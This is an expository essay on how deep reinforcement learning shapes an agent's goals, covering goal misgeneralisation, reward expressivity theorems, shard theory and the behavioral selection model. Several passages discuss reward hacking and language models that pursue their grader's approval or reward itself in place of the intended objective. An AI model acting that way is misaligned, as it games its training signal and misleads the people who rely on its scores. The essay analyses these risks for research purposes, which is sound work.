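# Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Produce Agents with Many Revisable Goals?

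## Reward, policy and goal in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions to take. The network acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that preceded a high score more likely. Researchers have used this method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies now also use it to train large language models. The score is usually a single number. People want many things at once, weigh them against each other and sometimes change their minds about them, and it is far from obvious that training with one number could produce an agent like that. Training could just as easily produce a network that is good at one task, one that follows instructions, or one that pursues the score itself.

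Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to steer a cartoon mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. This simple example makes most of the ideas in this section easier to follow, and the same vocabulary applies to robots and language models.

### How the training works

The mouse is the agent and the maze is its environment. At every time step the agent receives an observation (here a picture of the maze), takes an action (a move in some direction) and receives a reward, a number that training uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that preceded it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the observation from the state, which is the full condition of the environment. For example, a robot's camera shows one room, while the state includes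 the rest of the building. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for the field.

Rewards can be very sparse. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, give the case of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For the mouse, suppose the reward is 1 on reaching the cheese and 0 on every other step. Training tries to raise the discounted return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

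$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its tenth move has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, at the start, and one that reaches it on its twentieth has about 0.14. The discount therefore favours the shorter route even without a separate reward for speed.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network that takes in the picture and outputs a probability for each possible move. The value function gives the return an agent can expect on average if it starts from a given state and keeps following its policy. A square beside the cheese has a higher value than the end of a blind alley. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the value function "a compressed description of long-term consequence".

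Some algorithms, deep Q-learning among them, train the network to estimate the return from each possible action and then mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly. The simplest of those, REINFORCE, makes this change for each recorded step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(A | S, θ) is the probability the network gave to the action A that it took in state S. The gradient term, ∇ ln π, is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable in that state. The return G scales the change, and the small constant α limits its size. The action therefore becomes more probable after a positive return and, as Santana explains, less probable after a negative one.

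The method is crude because it raises the probability of every move in a successful run. If a mouse enters two blind alleys before finding the cheese, it reinforces the wrong turns along with the right ones. Good moves become more likely than bad ones only because, over thousands of runs, they are associated with larger returns. To reduce this noise, many algorithms compare each result with a baseline, typically an estimate of the value function, so that an action becomes more probable only if things went better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Langosco and colleagues used, is one of these algorithms. The agent's policy also generates the data it learns from, a complication that *From Approximation to Emergence* includes in its account of the process. A mouse that has come to favour the right-hand fork seldom visits the left side of the maze, so training seldom corrects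 what it would do there.

The update formula has terms for a state, an action, a return and the weights, but none for a goal. Reward acts on the network from outside, by scaling the changes to its weights. Silver and colleagues define reward as a special kind of observation, but the network that steers the mouse receives only the picture, not the score. Once training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and no longer need to compute a reward. What the mouse steers towards after that must come from the network and what is in front of the mouse.

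### Reward, intention and learned goal

People use "the goal" for what the designers want, what the training code rewards, and what the trained network acts on. In the maze, the designers want a mouse that finds cheese. The training code contains a reward function that returns 1 whenever the mouse steps onto the cheese's square and 0 on every other step. The trained network tends to steer the mouse in some way, which need not match what the designers want or what the code rewards.

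Langosco and colleagues showed this with a small change to the mazes. During training, they always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they then tested the mouse with the cheese somewhere else, it ignored the cheese and navigated competently to the upper right corner. The reward function was correct, but going to the corner had earned as much reward in training as going to the cheese. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that earned reward in training but that the designers did not intend.

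Their paper calls the training reward the "intended objective" and the goal that fits the mouse's behaviour the "behavioral objective". Those terms work for an experiment in which the code matches the programmer's intention, but the two can differ. Suppose the programmer forgets to end the episode when the mouse reaches the cheese. A mouse that keeps stepping on and off the cheese square then earns more reward than one that arrives and stays put. The network is doing what the code rewards, and the fault is that the code doesn't match the intention. Researchers use the term reward hacking for exploiting a flaw in how reward is computed to earn more of it.

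Sometimes designers' intentions are ambiguous without their noticing. In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "lines" or "yellow things", and rewarding only yellow lines doesn't distinguish the two. Turner (2022) argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that if the goal is also the only red object, training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

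Textbook language tends to blur these distinctions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, quote the field's standard introduction, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe an agent that is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This describes the learning process fairly well, but it is a hypothesis about the finished network, and the mouse that sits in a corner with no cheese is evidence against it. Abel and colleagues also complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, which probably adds to the confusion. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, makes a similar distinction for people and animals, arguing that a reward signal updates what a creature values but isn't what the creature aims at.

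Of the three, the learned goal is the hardest to identify. Anyone can read the reward function, and the designers can try to say what they meant. Researchers have to infer the learned goal from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues admit that more than one goal may fit what their agents did.

### Kinds of goal, and ways to revise one

A goal, in the strict sense needed here, is an outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists tell goals from habits by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that it had a goal. The corner-seeking mouse passes a comparable test, so it has a goal, though not a very sensible one. Its mazes all differ, so no memorised series of turns would get it to the corner.

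Suppose the network also receives a word with the picture, either "cheese" or "gem", and training rewards it for reaching the object the word names. The word is a supplied goal, one that arrives as input and changes when the input changes. Engineers call such a network a goal-conditioned policy. A standing goal, by contrast, is one that the trained network pursues without receiving it as input, as the first mouse did with its corner. A network that can respond to a thousand words can pursue a thousand supplied goals and still have only one standing goal, something like "go where the word points", or arguably none.

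An agent has multi-goal structure if it has two or more standing goals that can change separately and that it weighs against each other. A mouse with this structure might seek cheese and avoid a cat. It would accept a longer detour if the cat were closer and run more risk for a bigger cheese, and an experimenter could dull its interest in cheese without making it careless about cats. An agent could succeed at both tasks without this structure, since a single habit, such as hugging the left wall, might happen to satisfy both in every training maze. Abel and Ho give another reason to care about how goals combine. They imagine a rat with one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, while combining the goals before planning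 gives a route that collects all three.

A revisable goal is one whose content or weight can change. Claims about revision are hard to assess unless they specify what does the changing, and there are five candidates:

- Instruction. Someone replaces the word "cheese" with "gem" and the mouse turns round.
- New information. A runner in Abel and Ho's example wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps and starts to stretch, which changes only the plan. A doughnut in de Font-Reaulx's talk goes further: he wants it, reads "600 calories" and wants it less. (He offers this as a case of reflection, and the border is not sharp.)
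- Internal state. In Turner's account of eating pizza, the thought that lifts the slice to the mouth includes the condition "I'm hungry". A mouse with an energy gauge might seek cheese only when the gauge is low.
- Further training. The experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) start with agents that have had 3 million steps of maze training on one goal object, then give copies of them 3 million more on another. To measure what each agent now prefers, the experimenters run it through 100 episodes for every pair of objects and record which it reaches first.
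- The agent's own reflection. The agent examines its goals, finds, say, that two of them conflict, and alters one. The mouse could hardly do this. Its network is a feedforward one, which carries no memory from one step to the next.

With the weights frozen, only the first, second, third and fifth remain possible, and training must already have given the network the capacity for them. This makes them hard to interpret. A mouse that goes for cheese when its gauge is low and rests when it is high may be weighing food against rest, or it may have learned one fixed rule with two branches.

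### What researchers disagree about

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that maximising a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce every ability that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, planning, memory and some cunning in hiding its nuts. The related reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising some reward. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's motives but does not, in general, become one of them. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which describes human values as many influences on decisions, each active in its own contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarises the theory. Others expect powerful systems to end up pursuing reward for its own sake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*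 (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) presents this prediction alongside another, that such systems may acquire an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Silver and colleagues discuss the problem an agent has to solve and explicitly set aside the nature of the agent. They grant that reward-maximising behaviour may often match that of something pursuing separate goals. One could therefore accept their hypothesis about abilities and still think Turner is right about motives. The predictions do contradict each other about what the trained network is trying to achieve. According to Mallen and Shlegeris's analysis, training scores do little to settle this, because a network with any of the rival motives could get a top score.

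The answer matters because it changes what to expect from an agent outside training. Suppose three mice always found the cheese in the corner during training. One seeks cheese, one seeks the corner, and the third, which must be much cleverer, acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. Their training records are the same. If the cheese is moved, the corner-seeker still goes to the corner, while the other two go to the cheese. If the mice learn that the scoring program now rewards gems instead, the cheese-seeker keeps seeking cheese, while the reward-seeker switches to gems. Language models present the same difficulty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model pursuing the approval of its grader, the process that scores its output, behaves just like one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards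 the intended behaviour.

More varied training helps with part of this problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a larger region of the maze during training, the mouse did better at finding it in mazes where it could be anywhere. But as long as the reward is always at the cheese, moving the cheese can't show whether the mouse is seeking cheese or reward. A mouse with several standing goals is even harder to predict. We would need to know how far it would go out of its way for cheese when the corner is close by, and mazes where the cheese was always in the corner provide no evidence about that.

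In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen expects the motives of AI systems to keep changing after training, during deployment, particularly if the systems gain better memory, continual learning and deliberate control over how they learn. He also concedes that his model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which he thinks might be the dominant cause of AI motives.

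## What a single reward number can express

A designer who wants an agent with several goals has to express those goals in the training signal, which is usually one number at a time. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that this is no real restriction. His reward hypothesis, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues quote it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, or scalar, that the agent receives. "Expected" means averaged over chance, so a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 counts as 5. A good part of the dispute about the hypothesis concerns this averaging.

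Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, distinguish the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can represent, from their own hypothesis that reward is enough. Their hypothesis is about the abilities an agent would pick up in pursuing any one reward, even one as simple as +1 for every round pebble it collects.

Even so, they rely on the older hypothesis. They write that one reward signal can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually carry over to other problems. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a 2022 post by critics of this view, Sutton said more bluntly after a 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

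This is intuitively plausible. An agent that can do only one thing at a time has to settle every conflict between its objectives somehow, and a consistent way of settling them looks like a ranking, which can be written down with numbers. But reinforcement learning needs more than a ranking, because it adds rewards up over time and averages them over chance outcomes.

### Weighted sums

The standard way to turn several rewards into one is scalarisation, most often by a weighted sum:

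$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + w_2 R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

Each $R_i$ is the reward for one objective when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that objective counts. With fixed weights, the problem is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. Because expectation is linear, a policy's expected return on the combined reward is the same weighted sum of its expected returns on the separate rewards.

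Suppose a cleaning robot serves two flats. It can spend the day in either flat or split its time, but splitting wastes time on the stairs.

| Plan | Rooms upstairs | Rooms downstairs | Score with weights w and 1 − w | Worse-served flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All day upstairs | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| All day downstairs | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Split day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any w the designer chooses from 0 to 1, the scores 10w and 10(1 − w) add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the split day never wins. The robot cleans upstairs all day until w falls below one half, then switches to downstairs all day, so shifting weight towards the downstairs flat doesn't make it gradually fairer. (Two negative weights would select the split day, but only by rewarding the robot for cleaning as little as possible.) A robot that ranked the plans by how well they served the worse-off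 flat would choose the split day.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, describes the problem geometrically. The Pareto front is the set of options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. On a graph of the three plans, the split day sits in a dent in this front, inside the straight line between the two extremes, and no linear weighting favours an option in a dent.

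Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as the current state and action. They show that such a reward can rank all possible policies in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. A Markov reward therefore cannot express the rule of maximising the worse-served objective. It also cannot express strict priority among objectives, or maximising one subject to a minimum on another, except in degenerate cases where only one objective makes any difference. Skalse and Abate note the similarity to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

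This matters less if expressing a goal only requires making the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate grant that a Markov reward can do that for any one fixed, deterministic policy. The manager of the flats could give the robot 1 for splitting its day and 0 for anything else. But the manager would have to work out the best schedule in advance, and the reward wouldn't include the reason for choosing it. If a new lift made some other schedule worth six rooms to each flat, the robot would get nothing for following it. Skalse and Abate have a more practical reason for wanting a reward to express the whole ranking of policies. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

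### Rewards that depend on history

A better defense of the single number is to let the reward depend on the day so far. At each step, the reward is the increase in the smaller of the two room counts. With three rooms done upstairs and two downstairs, the next room downstairs earns 1 and the next one upstairs earns 0. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the smaller count at the end of the day, so the split day earns 4 and the other two earn 0. The reward is still one number per step, and it encodes the preference that no weighted sum could.

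Bowling and colleagues give the general recipe. If u(h) measures how good a history h is, the reward for the next experience t is the improvement it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

This also clears up an apparent contradiction about risk. Silver and colleagues include risk-averse preferences among the things a scalar can represent, while Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't express them. Both claims are correct because they are about different kinds of reward. An agent might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Scoring outcomes by the square root of the total matches this preference, giving 2.24 for the sure thing and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But the square root of a total isn't a sum of separate scores for each step, so the reward has to depend on the total so far.

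A program that computes a history-based reward has to store the history, and an agent that predicts its future reward needs the relevant part of it too. The robot needs only two running totals, and counts from 0 to 10 allow at most 121 combinations. A goal that depended on the exact order of events could require far more memory. If every step can go four ways, there are over a million possible histories of ten steps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Such rewards can also give less helpful feedback. The first room the robot cleans each day earns nothing, whichever flat it is in, because the smaller count is still zero.

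Designers can also easily get a nonlinear formula wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that generates scientific ideas and scores them against a checklist of yes-or-no items. Its designers want five primary items, including feasibility, to take priority over the secondary ones. Their formula counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts every item. As printed, the formula gives 5 to an idea that meets all five primary items and 6 to an idea that meets three primary and three secondary ones. An agent that maximised this reward would do best to fail two primary items. The error may be only in the write-up.

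History-based rewards can't capture every version of the robot's preference either. Suppose the robot works for a single day and tosses a coin to decide which flat gets all of it. Each flat can then expect five rooms. Someone who follows Skalse and Abate's rule, which maximises the smaller of the two expectations, prefers the toss to the split day. Someone who wants neither flat to go without doesn't prefer it, because the toss is certain to leave one flat with nothing. The history-based reward fits the second view and gives the toss 0. No scalar reward of any kind fits the first, because the toss would need a higher expected reward than either of its outcomes, and the expected reward of a fair toss is halfway between the two.

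### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A task can be impossible to express with a Markov reward even when its objectives don't conflict. Suppose the robot now works in one flat, where morning and evening shifts alternate whatever it does. In each shift it can sweep or mop. The owner wants both done every day, in either order, so two policies are acceptable (sweep then mop, mop then sweep) and two are not (sweep twice, mop twice).

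Write $d_m$ and $d_e$ for the discounted number of mornings and evenings to come. These are the same for every policy, because the robot's actions have no effect on the time of day. The value of sweeping in the morning and mopping in the evening is

$$V_{SM} = d_m R(m,S) + d_e R(e,M)$$

and the other three policies have values of the same form. Adding the two acceptable ones gives

$$V_{SM} + V_{MS} = d_m[R(m,S) + R(m,M)] + d_e[R(e,S) + R(e,M)] = V_{SS} + V_{MM}$$

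The totals are equal because each pair of policies contains every action in every shift exactly once. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no Markov reward can rank them that way. For example, a reward of 1 for sweeping in the morning and 1 for mopping in the evening gives one acceptable policy 2 a day and the other 0, while sweeping twice and mopping twice each earn 1.

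Abel and colleagues prove their main theorem using a task of this form, with two unlabelled states and two actions. The theorem is that for some environments and tasks, no Markov reward function expresses the task, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of particular sequences of events. In a later summary, Abel and Ho claim the result holds for any finite environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a designer can reward whichever action they prefer.

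Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for every setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the robot example, where the trouble came from wanting any of several very different behaviours. Designers can check a task with an efficient algorithm from the paper, which finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

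Adding memory to the state lets a Markov reward express the sweeping task. If we split the evening into "evening after sweeping" and "evening after mopping", and give the robot 1 for mopping in the first and 1 for sweeping in the second, both acceptable policies earn 1 a day and the others earn 0. The reward is Markov again because the state records which chore the robot has already done. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on the problem, presents an algorithm that builds this kind of enlarged process from a description of a history-dependent reward. Reward machines do something similar by attaching a small memory to the reward, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a proof that, in a two-state environment, they can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't.

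### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and they also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of prospects. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana. Preferences that satisfy all four amount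 to maximising the expected value of some utility function, but that function can depend on the whole history.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. For any two prospects A and B and any experience t that might come before them,

$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

Each side is a gamble with probabilities p and 1 − p, t · A means t followed by A, and ~ marks indifference. In terms of utility this simplifies to

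$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Adding the same experience before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary with the experience, so the preference can shrink but not reverse. The sweeping task requires a reversal, because the owner prefers mopping in the evening after a morning of sweeping, and sweeping after a morning of mopping. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a very similar form of reward from preferences they call memoryless.

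The remedy depends on which axiom a goal violates. The sweeping task and the smaller room count violate only the fifth, and adding memory fixes this. The preference for tossing a coin between the flats violates independence, because someone who finds the two lopsided days equally bad should find a toss between them just as bad. Strict priorities violate continuity. If not breaking a window comes before any amount of cleaning, then no chance of breakage, however small, is worth a cleaner flat. More memory doesn't help with either of these violations.

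Completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes can be compared, is a different kind of restriction. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues observe that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable, and that a designer who writes a reward function has to reject that view. They want the field to recognize this assumption, not to give up reward. The assumption is substantial for an agent with many goals, because a single reward settles every trade-off in advance, including those the designer never thought about.

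### Vector rewards

Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the agent its rewards as a vector, a list with one number per objective, and combine them later. The agent can then apply strict priorities directly, or judge each option by its worse-served objective, and it can cope better when priorities change. Suppose sweeping a hall scores 6 for tidiness and 1 for quiet, while dusting it scores 2 and 4. With equal weights, sweeping wins by 3.5 to 3. If a baby arrives and the weight on quiet rises to 0.8, dusting wins by 3.6 to 2. An agent that kept the separate scores can switch at once, but one that learned only the totals, 3.5 and 3, must learn again from new rewards. In longer tasks, the agent also needs to learn estimates for policies suited to other weights, which researchers call multi-policy learning.

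This is revision by instruction, in which someone supplies new weights and the agent follows them. Vamplew and colleagues want human overseers to review what a system has done and adjust its trade-offs. They also think separate estimates would help a system recognise a trade-off it has never faced. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and a system that has never weighed animal safety against production could shut down or ask someone. Their argument doesn't imply that the system would reconsider its objectives by itself.

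Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that vectors have a formal advantage, because two rewards with minimum totals can handle a task of the sweep-or-mop kind. Suppose sweeping scores (0, 0), mopping scores (1, −1), and the discount is 0.9. A policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. Mopping once a day passes, with totals of about 5 and −5. Never mopping fails because its first total is 0, and always mopping fails because its second is −10. Miura proves that this method works for any finite list of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy.

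The example is less multi-objective than it looks, because both rewards measure the amount of mopping, one with the sign reversed. Together they set a minimum and a maximum on that amount. These limits apply to expected totals, so a robot that chose at random in every shift would meet them, even though it would sweep twice or mop twice on half of all days. Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressive power requires breaking at least one of the axioms.

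Vamplew and colleagues also think an agent trained on one number could build several internal rewards for itself. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced animals with hunger, thirst and many other drives. An agent could likewise learn to treat events that predict its reward as rewarding in themselves, which would give it quicker feedback. But they argue that designers would do better to build in several objectives from the start, because the agent would otherwise have to modify its own internal structure. That is sensible engineering advice, but it is weak evidence about what deep reinforcement learning produces when nobody follows it, because training changes a network's internal structure whether or not the designers planned for several objectives.

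### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) raise a narrower objection than earlier critics, which is that many biological goals are limits to stay within, not quantities to maximise. They accept that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and if their weights vary with context, the state can include the context.

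Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 10% risk of death, staying in the burrow brings neither, and the budget is 5%. The best policy is to forage with probability one half. A scalar reward has to assign a penalty to risk. If the penalty is low, the animal should always forage, and if it is high, never. At exactly one penalty the two options tie, but then so does every mixture of them, so the reward doesn't favour foraging with probability one half over any other probability. As Hamidi and Deacon note, every scalar-reward objective has a best policy that involves no randomising.

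The mathematics is right, but its application to animals is more doubtful. Hamidi and Deacon motivate the budget by pointing out that quantities such as body temperature have lethal limits. But a lethal limit applies to what happens in an actual life, not to an average over possible lives. An animal could rank death as a very bad outcome without breaking any axiom. They also argue that completeness fails because organisms in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. That may be true of evolution as a whole, but it doesn't follow that any individual grasshopper has incomplete preferences.

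Other work tries to extend the theory. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for problems with strictly prioritised objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom to a fixed discount. Its approach adds a running "stock" of past reward to the state, and Abel and Ho credit this with allowing goals such as keeping a total within a given range. The stock is a more practical form of the memory repair. Concave utility reinforcement learning goes further by scoring a policy with a concave function of how often it visits each state and takes each action, which makes the weighted sum a special case. One Markov reward can't express everything, so the open question is how often the exceptions justify the extra machinery.

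### Specifying a goal and learning it

All of these results concern what a reward can specify. In their 2021 paper, Abel and colleagues explicitly ignore how reward shapes learning and judge a reward by the values it assigns to policies, whether or not any network would find those policies. A trained network can behave very differently from what its reward specifies. In Langosco and colleagues' mouse example, the reward fully expressed "reach the cheese," but the trained network went to the corner.

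We also can't infer the number of goals in a network from the number of terms in its reward function. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and that two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. A designer can write the same reward as a sum of fifty terms or as a single rule, and REINFORCE receives the same returns either way. Training on a weighted sum for cheese and safety doesn't necessarily produce two standing goals, and the theorems don't rule out a network acquiring several goals from a reward that expresses only one. Abel and colleagues leave it to future work whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

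## What kinds of goals reward training should produce

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have tried to predict from the training process which goals a network will acquire. Some go through training update by update and ask which computations are strengthened. Others start from the end of training and ask which motives would have earned enough reward to persist. Both groups rely much more on arguments and thought experiments than on data.

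### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues against the assumption, common among researchers, that a clever enough agent would come to want reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, a human reward optimiser would rather have the brain's reward signal without any pizza than have pizza without the signal.

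Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network. At that moment the network is probably computing where the trash is and how to grip it, so the update strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates, so it has no particular reason to. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it much less tempting to assume the robot must want reward.

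A toy calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose a network either acts or doesn't, and acts with probability

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 when a certain computation is active (say, "there is trash in view" or "this will earn reward") and 0 when it isn't. The weight $w_i$ is how strongly that computation pushes towards acting. If the network acts and gets a return of G, REINFORCE changes each weight by

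$$\Delta w_i = \alpha \, G \, (1-\pi) \, x_i$$

An inactive computation has $x_i = 0$, so its weight stays the same. A robot that never thinks about reward therefore doesn't learn to act for reward, however much it gets. If both computations are active, both weights grow by the same amount. Turner also accepts that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes a little more inclined to act for reward. But training a deep network also changes what it computes, an important effect that the calculation leaves out. Computations about reward could therefore appear later.

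One objection is that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue it. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that aim to pass them on. This is a good reply to the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

Another objection is based on theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. In Turner's example, after enough repetitions, the agent would travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug. But the theorems apply only if the algorithm covers every possibility. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself,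 and an agent that has never taken the drug has not been updated by its reward.

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly. The argument is weaker for a system that acts by predicting the reward of each plan and picking the highest. He also wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model. This was a large gap, because a language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the computation "this will earn reward" can be active from the first update. Turner has since acknowledged this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

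### How shards form and compete

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of what reward produces instead. *Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, describes it as a research programme on how an agent's reinforcement relates to the values it learns. The CHAI summary begins with the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Similar situations then trigger those thoughts more readily, and the person acquires a lasting pull towards friendship, which is a shard. Udell and Noosphere89, in a reference entry, define shards as computations in a biological or artificial neural network that steer behaviour when certain contexts activate them.

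Several shards can be active at once and favour different actions. Pope and Turner describe the result as a kind of bidding, but in an artificial network the bids could be numbers that add up. Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese by a short route or a long one, and a cat may be close to the short route or far from it. The cheese shard adds 3 to the short route's score and 1 to the long route's. The cat shard subtracts 3 from the short route's score if the cat is close and 1 if it is far away. The short route then wins 2 to 1 when the cat is far away, but the long route wins 1 to 0 when the cat is close. If doubling the amount of cheese doubles the cheese shard's contribution to each score, the mouse takes the short route even when the cat is close, because it wins 3 to 2.

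This mouse has multiple goals, and it could have acquired them from a single reward number. But a shard isn't necessarily a goal. In Turner's pizza story, reward also strengthens the routine of taking out a wallet at the cash register, which is only a habit. A network could have hundreds of influences like that and no standing goals. Shard theory also gives no clear rule for separating and counting shards, so it is difficult to refute without looking inside a network, as Turner and others later did with one that solves mazes.

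Turner thinks generally intelligent agents will probably place some value on reward, as many people do, but have stronger values about the world.

### Which motives training selects

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris divide whatever drives an agent's behaviour into cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the probabilities of many actions in many contexts. Training selects a pattern, increasing its influence, to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that training reinforces. A motivation is a pattern that favours whichever actions the agent believes will lead to some result, which can be as large as world peace or as small as a closing bracket after an opening one.

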